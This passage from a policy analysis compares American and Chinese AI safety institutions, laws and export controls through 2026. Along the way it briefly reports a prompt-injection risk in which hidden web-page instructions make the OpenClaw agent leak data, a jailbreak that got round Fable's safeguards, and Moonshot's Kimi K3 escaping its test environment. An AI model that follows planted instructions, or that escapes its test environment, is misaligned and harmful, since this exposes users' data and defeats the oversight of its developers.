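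| CAICT (China) | Studies and tests models under the industry ministry | A research academy with many other tasks | Open models, and models that companies enter for assessment | Benchmark that lists deception, loss of control and misuse |
| TC260's AI Safety Working Group (China) | Drafts national standards | Leaders come from other institutions | Writes standards and does not run a testing programme | A list of standards to draft |
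| CnAISDA (China) | Represents China abroad; advises the government | No dedicated staff or budget of its own in 2025 | None of its own | Its members publish separately |

These figures are not enough to compare spending. CAICT's safety testers work inside an academy that also studies telecommunications, and the leaders of TC260's group have jobs elsewhere. The American figure is two years old and covers the office's first budget.

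CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. After the renaming, CAISI still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons.

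In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but the announcement included no results. Meta was not among the companies named.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then check whether a model could provide detailed information about pathogens, which a public chatbot's refusals might hide. This access is the best evidence in the announcement that somebody in Washington takes misuse seriously, because an office that existed to reassure voters wouldn't need it. But CAISI's testing also serves competition with China, as the Action Plan intended. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese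 company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The testing is therefore moderate evidence of worry about misuse and weak evidence of worry about loss of control.

CAISI can request models but has no power to compel companies to provide them. Bills to establish it permanently in law had not passed by May 2026, so a later commerce secretary could close it. It is also vulnerable to political disputes. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run it, but the administration pushed him out after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, White House officials were in a dispute with Anthropic and disliked his ties to the company. Chris Fall replaced him.

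The office changed its name again after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions with both innocent and dangerous uses. Scale AI, which sells testing services, built it with the center and ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use, and they did not become more cautious as the risk rose and the benefit fell.

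According to Scale's head of policy, the government chose chemistry as the subject of the test, which suggests that officials had a specific fear. But a model that scores 67 per cent on ambiguous chemistry questions may be useless to someone building a weapon. On 24 November 2026 the center asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what that person could already do, which is a better measure of danger than an exam score. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, and the finished guide will be voluntary.

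CAICT is the closest Chinese equivalent because it tests models. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024, but the results it published in 2025 covered less than the original framework, mainly hallucinations and the security of coding models. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, adds what CAICT calls frontier safety. According to AI Safety in China, this covers models' self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. As described, the benchmark addresses loss of control more explicitly than anything CAISI has published.

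CAICT has been slow to run the new tests it announced. Its first results of 2026 covered AI agents on phones and other devices, which produced little harmful content but often failed to refuse malicious tasks. The categories it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China could not say when CAICT would test the frontier risks. ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, lists some of the tests in that round, including the security of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for building models. Companies register to take part in June and July and receive certificates. They can therefore choose not to take part, as American companies can with CAISI.

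CAICT also publishes most of its results without naming the models. In November 2025, for example, it reported that a Chinese reasoning model released that year was tested with attempts to trick it, and its output of harmful content rose by 200 per cent. A customer or a foreign government would want to know which model it was. The secrecy protects companies and probably makes them more willing to take part, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether a bad result ever changed a release. The same is true of most of CAISI's evaluations.

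TC260 created its AI Safety Working Group on 20 March 2026, having previously handled AI in a group that also covered technologies such as quantum computing. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the deputies come from the national cyber emergency team, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks, but the priorities TC260 published on 4 April were more ordinary: classifying the security of applications, measuring how mature companies' security is, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. A standard for agents or guardrails could reduce the danger from a runaway system. None of the six priorities is about weapons or self-copying models, although the Framework TC260 had published six months earlier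 discussed both.

CnAISDA has the name that foreigners look for, but it is the Chinese body least involved in testing. It began in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report that its listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. They found that it existed mainly to speak for China in international discussions and wasn't set up to evaluate models, though some of its members do, for example by checking whether a model would advise on dangerous chemicals. They attribute the government's support mostly to a wish to take part in global governance, which would make CnAISDA's existence weak evidence of official worry. The experts who lead it do seem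 to be worried, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

The United States has a stronger record of testing for misuse, because CAISI has had access to unreleased models with their safeguards off and there is no public evidence that a Chinese body has had the same. Neither country has much of a record of testing for loss of control. CAICT has named the subject but has not yet published the tests, and CAISI's published work is mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and the security of agents.

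### What Chinese law requires

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, and officials apply this requirement to nearly every public chatbot. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

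The assessment mostly tests what the model will say. The standard that assessors use sorts its 31 risks into five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medicine. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's question bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. A separate bank holds questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. To stop companies from making chatbots that refuse everything, the standard also limits refusals to 5 per cent on a third set of questions, which are harmless. Officials then question the service themselves before they approve it.

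Even if the CAC added biological weapons to this list, the test would be poor. It measures refusals, so a model with detailed knowledge of pathogens and a good filter would pass. A pass mark of 95 per cent may be tolerable for political content, but a model that passes could still answer a terrorist who asks the same question twenty times.

The CAC's powers continue after launch. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and the authorities can order a company to suspend the service. No American agency has a comparable general power over chatbots. But these powers are equally useful for political control, so they are weak evidence that Beijing fears a catastrophe.

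Neither of two newer texts fills the gap. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to support algorithm research, build computing and data resources, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, but it creates no duties for developers. The law's larger fines are for general failures of network security. TC260's emergency-response guidelines of September 2025 do address companies, but they are voluntary and apply only after something has gone wrong with a service, so they do not cover a company that discovers a dangerous ability in a laboratory.

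Since December 2023, China's research ethics rules have required institutions that do sensitive AI research to set up ethics committees, and certain projects need a second review by outside experts. These include projects on algorithms able to mobilize public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems that could affect safety or health. A frontier developer's work might fall into either category, but neither category requires reviewers to assess weapons risks.

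Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, according to Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview that ChinAI summarized in March 2026, Zhang described the rules as relying mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Zhang is well informed, as the university has helped draft proposals for a national AI law. The description would also fit the United States quite well.

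Regulation of AI agents is moving faster. Early in 2026 many people in China installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. On 5 February the industry ministry warned about insecure versions through its vulnerability database, and in March the national cyber emergency team described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

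That history helps explain the phrase "operational loss of control" in the May 2026 policy on agents. In the months before, officials had worried about agents that leak data, misread instructions or obey an intruder. The phrase most likely refers to an agent that does something its user did not want and cannot quickly stop, and only at the extreme to a system that escapes human control altogether. The controls for these two problems overlap, so the policy is useful against both, but it would be wrong to read the phrase as a statement about human survival.

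The planned mandatory standard on agents could matter more than the policy. Chinese law forbids anyone to sell or provide products and services that fail a mandatory standard, but companies may ignore a recommended standard unless a regulator relies on it. If the drafters include limits on agents' permissions, human approval for risky operations and reliable shutdown, China will have a binding rule against one route to loss of control. In the United States, CAISI announced an initiative on agents in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises "industry-led" standards and research on agent security, and lists public trust and American dominance among the aims. Compliance will be voluntary.

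Chinese legal scholars have proposed going further. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has outlined a fourth version of its model AI law, which would require developers to monitor and assess foundation models to prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread between systems. Zhang's university has published similar ideas. These are academic drafts, and according to AI Safety in China, it is unclear whether Beijing will pass a comprehensive AI law.

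### What American law requires

No federal law requires an American company to test a model for catastrophic risks, tell the government what it finds or delay a release. The reporting requirement in Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest, but it ended when the order was revoked.

Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic alarmed officials in April 2026 by limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, developers may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A draft had allowed 90 days, and the White House cancelled a planned signing in May because Trump feared the order would weaken American companies against China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*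 (2026), a report from NPR. The final text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order is also narrower than a general safety review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA must design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and only a model above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, said the order would apply to large jumps in cyber ability such as Mythos and not to each new version of an existing model. A model that is excellent at virology but ordinary at hacking could therefore fall outside the order.

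The engineer Mingyan Liu criticizes the order's design in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The order also lets companies and officials choose "trusted partners" for early access without publishing any criteria. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments. A Chinese developer waiting for the CAC's approval could make a similar objection to unaccountable secrecy.

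Companies made broader promises on 29 September 2026 in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Trump, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor the abilities and alignment of frontier models during training and after release. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats. Each company should have an internal monitoring team, commission an outside assessment and give the results to an independent committee of its board.

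The accord covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409 because it includes biology and how models behave during training. But it is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Under the consistency rule, it should count about as much as the safety commitments that Chinese companies sign, unless companies publish the outside assessments or a regulator starts to rely on them. The president's signature makes it somewhat stronger evidence about the government, but he gave up nothing by signing.

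On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The Force has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. They are due in about February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Force had told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

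The task force's charter gives it no power to punish anyone, although the warning sounds like a command. Agencies whose heads belong to the Force may have relevant powers, and companies that sell to the government have reasons to cooperate. The Force is still a stronger signal than another speech about guardrails, because the administration has given Clayton, a senior official, a deadline and responsibility for biological risks. The new vocabulary created no duties for developers, because the September order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now.

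The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has firmer powers. It can demand documents and testimony, and it can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It could act, for example, against a company that told customers it never releases models above a certain level of danger and then released one. The FTC enforces consumer protection law and does not license models, so it would normally act after a release. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories.

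### The state laws

The binding American duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

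The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons and models that evade their developer's control, which makes it more specific about catastrophe than any binding Chinese rule described here. But the law relies on disclosure. The state does not examine a model before release, and a company largely chooses the promises it must then keep.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No other American rule would have come as close to a power to stop a release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the law more like California's. Illinois's AI laws of 2024 and 2025 deal with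 ordinary harms, namely discrimination in hiring and chatbots that act as therapists.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. He cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so only Congress or the courts can remove these duties. The order is evidence against federal concern about AI catastrophe, but it does not mention that risk, and much of the administration's objection was to rules on discrimination. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, treats the June order on testing as a continuation of the same policy, in which regulation must not stifle innovation.

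The earlier comparison of offices left out state officials because they do not speak for the American government. State laws matter for what an American company must do, but they should not be taken as evidence that the federal government is worried. If anything, it has worked against them.

The November 2026 election may change federal law more than any of these orders. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. He thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but that overriding a president's veto would be much harder, since it takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. He lists compulsory incident reports and "kill switches" among the measures that might attract enough Republicans. Wiblin wants strong legislation,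 so his view of what could pass may be optimistic. Compulsory reporting to Congress was still a proposal when he wrote.

### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 two companies with large incomes, one in San Francisco and one in Beijing, finish testing new models, each trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each company finds that its model, with refusals switched off, gives a biology graduate enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. Neither company has released its model or wants anyone to be hurt.

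Federal law does not require the American company to tell anyone that day. If it has an agreement with CAISI, it will probably share the result, and CAISI may already have found the problem itself. If it has no agreement, CAISI cannot make it share the result. Executive Order 14409 does not help unless the model is also exceptionally good at hacking. Under the White House accord, the company should inform its board committee and have outsiders assess the danger, but no one can sue it under the accord if it doesn't.

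California law has more effect. A laboratory finding probably would not start the 15-day deadline, because a "critical safety incident" mostly requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test. But the company must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees from using its own models internally. If it releases the model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment, though it may remove details that would endanger the public. Whether the release is legal depends mostly on the company's own framework. If the company promised to withhold any model this dangerous until certain safeguards were in place, releasing it without them would break the law, but if the framework allows release with an ordinary filter, the release is legal.

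No American official has a standing power to stop a company from releasing an advanced model. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the FTC could investigate afterwards. The president could try an emergency power such as the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand reports, but the company could challenge him in court with some reason for confidence. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian". The courts protected Anthropic when it wanted more safeguards than the government did, and a company that wanted fewer could ask for the same protection.

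In practice the people who can stop the release are the company's executives and directors, as they were when Anthropic held back Mythos. Fear of lawsuits after a disaster would give them another reason to stop it. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a further safeguard outside the company, because someone using the model's advice might have to order some. By late November 2026 the United States had a national policy for this screening, according to thezvi in *AI #196*.

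China's rules on generative AI do not apply to unreleased models, and they do not expressly require companies to report dangerous abilities found in testing. The company's ethics committee should discuss such a finding. Managers would probably also call the industry ministry or the CAC, since officials expect "timely reporting" and would punish a company that surprised them. China's Biosecurity Law forbids developing biological weapons, but a company does not break it by accidentally discovering that its model could help make them. The same is true under American criminal law.

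The company does need approval to offer the model as a public chatbot. The CAC can refuse to register it, demand changes, or suspend it after launch. No American agency could do any of this. But the 31 risks in the assessment do not include help with biological weapons, and the model's answers are tested with the filter on. The company could therefore pass without anyone asking about pathogens, and the CAC may never learn of a reason to stop the release.

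The company might also publish the model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, so that anyone can download the model and remove its filter. The registration rules were written for services to the Chinese public, and putting a file online may not count as one. The CAC can suspend a service, but that wouldn't stop people from using weights they had already copied. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or to track where they spread, according to AI Safety in China. They think such models don't yet need urgent regulation but could soon, and propose a permanent centre to assess them. An American company could also release the same file without federal permission.

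If a senior Chinese official heard about the danger in time, a telephone call would probably be enough to make the company comply, whatever the rules on registration. The company could not expect a Beijing court to protect it. An American official could make the same call, and after September's accord most executives would at least listen, but they could legally refuse.

The CAC could add weapons questions to its assessment and require tests of unfiltered models by revising its own rules and standards. The first sign of this would probably be a new plan from TC260's working group. The US government would need an act of Congress to gain the power to stop a model's release, and either Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Clayton's recommendations, due about February 2027, will give an early indication of whether Trump might sign.

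## What has either government given up for safety?

Federal law gives no American official a standing power to keep an advanced model off the market. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for eighteen days by treating access to them as an export. Of the steps that either government took that year with AI misuse as a plausible motive, this one involved the largest sacrifice. A sacrifice shows worry only if an unworried government would not have made it, so each case requires an estimate of what the government gave up and a check for other motives. The usual other motive is competition between the two countries, along with political control in China and money in the United States.

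### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to chosen partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both off for all customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US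 Order* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, and had got the model to identify software flaws. The company replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a minor finding. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it also reported that CAISI, the government's own testers, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The administration blamed the company, and a senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

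The suspension hurt others besides Anthropic. Cybersecurity firms lost a tool they used for defence, and foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. A Japanese laboratory promptly advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. The suspension also damaged the administration's own policy of getting the world to build on American AI, which included an export programme.

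Fear of a serious cyberattack could explain the letter, and so could rivalry with China. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and the legal provision it relied on covers countries such as China and Russia. It also left Americans free to use the models, although an American criminal could misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign one. Yet rivalry with China doesn't explain why a Canadian or British employee of Anthropic needed a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls a worldwide requirement on the letter's grounds unprecedented.

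A third explanation, a grudge against Anthropic, may account for why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request, but not for why officials wanted both companies' models restricted. The Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. But Washington had no such quarrel with OpenAI, and it still asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

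The suspension is therefore fairly good evidence that the administration was worried about AI-assisted hacking in June 2026. If worried governments were twice as likely to do this as unworried ones, which is only a guess, a 50 per cent probability that the administration was worried would rise to about 67 per cent. The suspension is almost no evidence of worry about loss of control, since the letter concerned people misusing a model.

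The department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June, after what Lutnick described as an evaluation of "diversion risks" (the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands). In return, Anthropic blocked the reported technique, which meant refusing more harmless requests, and promised the government earlier access to new models. The episode left no rule in place. The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful, because the department had long advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. One customer sued, and Representative Sam Liccardo wrote to Lutnick on 18 June questioning the new use of export powers.

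### Chips for China

Chip controls are the American policy that costs American companies most visibly, and officials often defend them as a security measure. In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. By July the government had decided to grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, for a 25 per cent share.

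The formal rule followed in January 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it allowed chips 13 times as powerful as those previously permitted but limited exports of each product to half the number that American customers received. The Council's analysis called the rule "strategically incoherent". It would block most sales if applied strictly and address none of the concerns behind export controls if applied loosely.

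Neither the ban on the H20 nor its reversal looks like a response to catastrophic risk. A desire to stay ahead of China would explain the ban, and a desire for revenue and Chinese customers would explain lifting it. Officials who feared what Chinese laboratories might build by accident would have been unlikely to accept a share of Nvidia's revenue in exchange. The H200 decision is mild evidence against such a fear, though its practical effect may have been small. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

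On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which the old rules did not prevent. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. That is roughly what 570 of the strongest chips allowed into China under January's rule provide. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that shipments of certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too.

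The rule hurts chipmakers and friendly countries that host data centres, and it annoyed Beijing three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. But the licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing it rents, not on whether it tests its models or what they can do, so a Chinese company with excellent safeguards faces the same barrier as one with none. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is a kind of safety argument, but one for going faster.

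Scandal explains the timing of the rule better than fear does. The rule came after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of a company suspected of diverting chips to China. Even a policy about rivalry had waited for diplomacy. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

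The November rule also removed a safeguard, the Biden administration's requirement for a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (the trained parameters needed to run them). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the Trump administration had never enforced the requirement before formally deleting it. A month earlier, China had proposed requiring licences for weights, with the same threshold of 10^26 training operations.

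### China's open models

China's leading developers publish many of their best models as open weights, which lets hackers run them privately and remove the safeguards. Restricting these releases is the clearest example of a safety measure Beijing could take that would mean giving up a great deal. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, according to Just Security. According to Tech Policy Press, open release also makes up for China's shortage of chips, because a startup that can't afford to serve the whole world can let users run its model on their own machines. It also wins goodwill abroad and undercuts American companies' prices.

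In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards were very easy to bypass, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of its test environment. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and the next day Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as translated in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

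Xi may have meant less than that English phrase implies. Colville notes in ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* that Xi used a four-character slogan, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), which first appeared in a 2017 policy document and seems to refer broadly to sharing. Still, Alibaba announced two days later that its next Qwen model would be open, though the previous one was closed. In November the CAC, whose guidance produced the warnings about runaway AI, co-hosted a conference whose main theme was open source.

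Chinese support for open weights shows that Beijing was unwilling in 2026 to give up much to reduce misuse. It doesn't show indifference to misuse, because open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one from the Chinese company Z.AI to investigate the July intrusion into its systems after more restricted American models proved less useful, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", which would treat riskier models differently.

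The same rule applies to Washington. Trump's Action Plan also encouraged open models and left release to developers. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, but they chose to do so and it protects their revenue, so the US government gives up nothing. China's policy is more dangerous in practice because the models it covers are nearer the frontier, and China would give up more by changing it for the same reason.

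### China's export controls of October 2026

Chinese officials began discussing export limits in June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 23, six would be banned from export and seventeen would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm. The ministries took comments until 15 November. The bans and licences were still proposals on 20 November, when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) appeared, but companies have had to register exports of all 40 technologies since the day of the announcement.

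Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes one proposed ban on AI that is highly successful at writing malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying itself. TC260 had covered self-replication only in voluntary guidance, but companies would have to obey this ban. The commerce ministry's explanation also sounds like TC260's. Its spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure by "non-state actors or malicious entities" and wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

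The rest of the list fits that explanation badly. The draft would require licences for chip designs, computing clusters and translation systems for languages spoken in China. It would ban exports of certain very accurate deepfake detectors, which are a safety tool. For large models, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
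- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the draft's first threshold by 20 October and that four had passed the second. Under the third condition, a model could need a licence because it is one of the safest in the world. That fits an effort by the ministries to keep valuable technology in China much better than an effort to contain dangerous models.

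ChinaTalk divides the rules into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and places the controls on frontier models mainly in the first group. The draft would also let the ministry block sales like that of Manus, an AI agent startup that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reversed that deal by other means.

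The controls would also require China to give up less than they first appear to. They exempt technology that is already public, and open-source exports would qualify for streamlined procedures such as automatic licences. Concordia AI headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight" (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). The controls apply only to exports, so a company could develop a self-copying hacking system in Shenzhen and use it there without breaking them, though China has other laws against cyberattacks. Lutnick's June letter had the same gap, since it left Americans free to use a model that he thought too dangerous for foreigners.

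The cyber ban is moderate evidence that the Chinese government worries about misuse. If the ministries adopt it unchanged, it will be China's most explicit legal rule on the subject. The controls on large models are much weaker evidence, because a country that had only just caught up with its rival would want them anyway.

### What Chinese developers held back

Chinese companies limited some releases in the second half of 2026. Z.AI reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. In November Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking capabilities before releasing it. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

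Moonshot published the most detail. It removed data about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October, and said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81 per cent on the company's own test, against 90.5 per cent for a version without the precautions, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Business Times. Nobody has verified these figures independently. The sacrifice was modest, since the model still beat its predecessor. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that it also came within a few points of Anthropic's model on an important benchmark.

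It is hard to say how much the state influenced these decisions. The Bloomberg report says the companies acted after a series of government signals, but this does not show that the signals caused them to act. Moonshot announced its model eight days after the draft controls, too soon for the draft to have prompted a change to the training data. It could have been responding to the talks that had gone on since June, or protecting its reputation with foreign customers. Z.AI took part in those talks and staged its release two months before the draft, so officials could have asked it privately for caution. Alibaba had closed its previous flagship before these events, so it may simply have wanted to charge for access.

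No public document shows a Chinese official ordering a company to weaken or withhold a model because it might cause a catastrophe. The American record is better here, because OpenAI has said that the request it received came from the government. In 2023, Chinese companies did hold back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. The delay set back an industry trying to catch up with ChatGPT, which shows that Beijing will slow its own companies to control a technology. But those rules were mainly about content, so the delay is little evidence of a fear of catastrophe.

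### The calls to slow down

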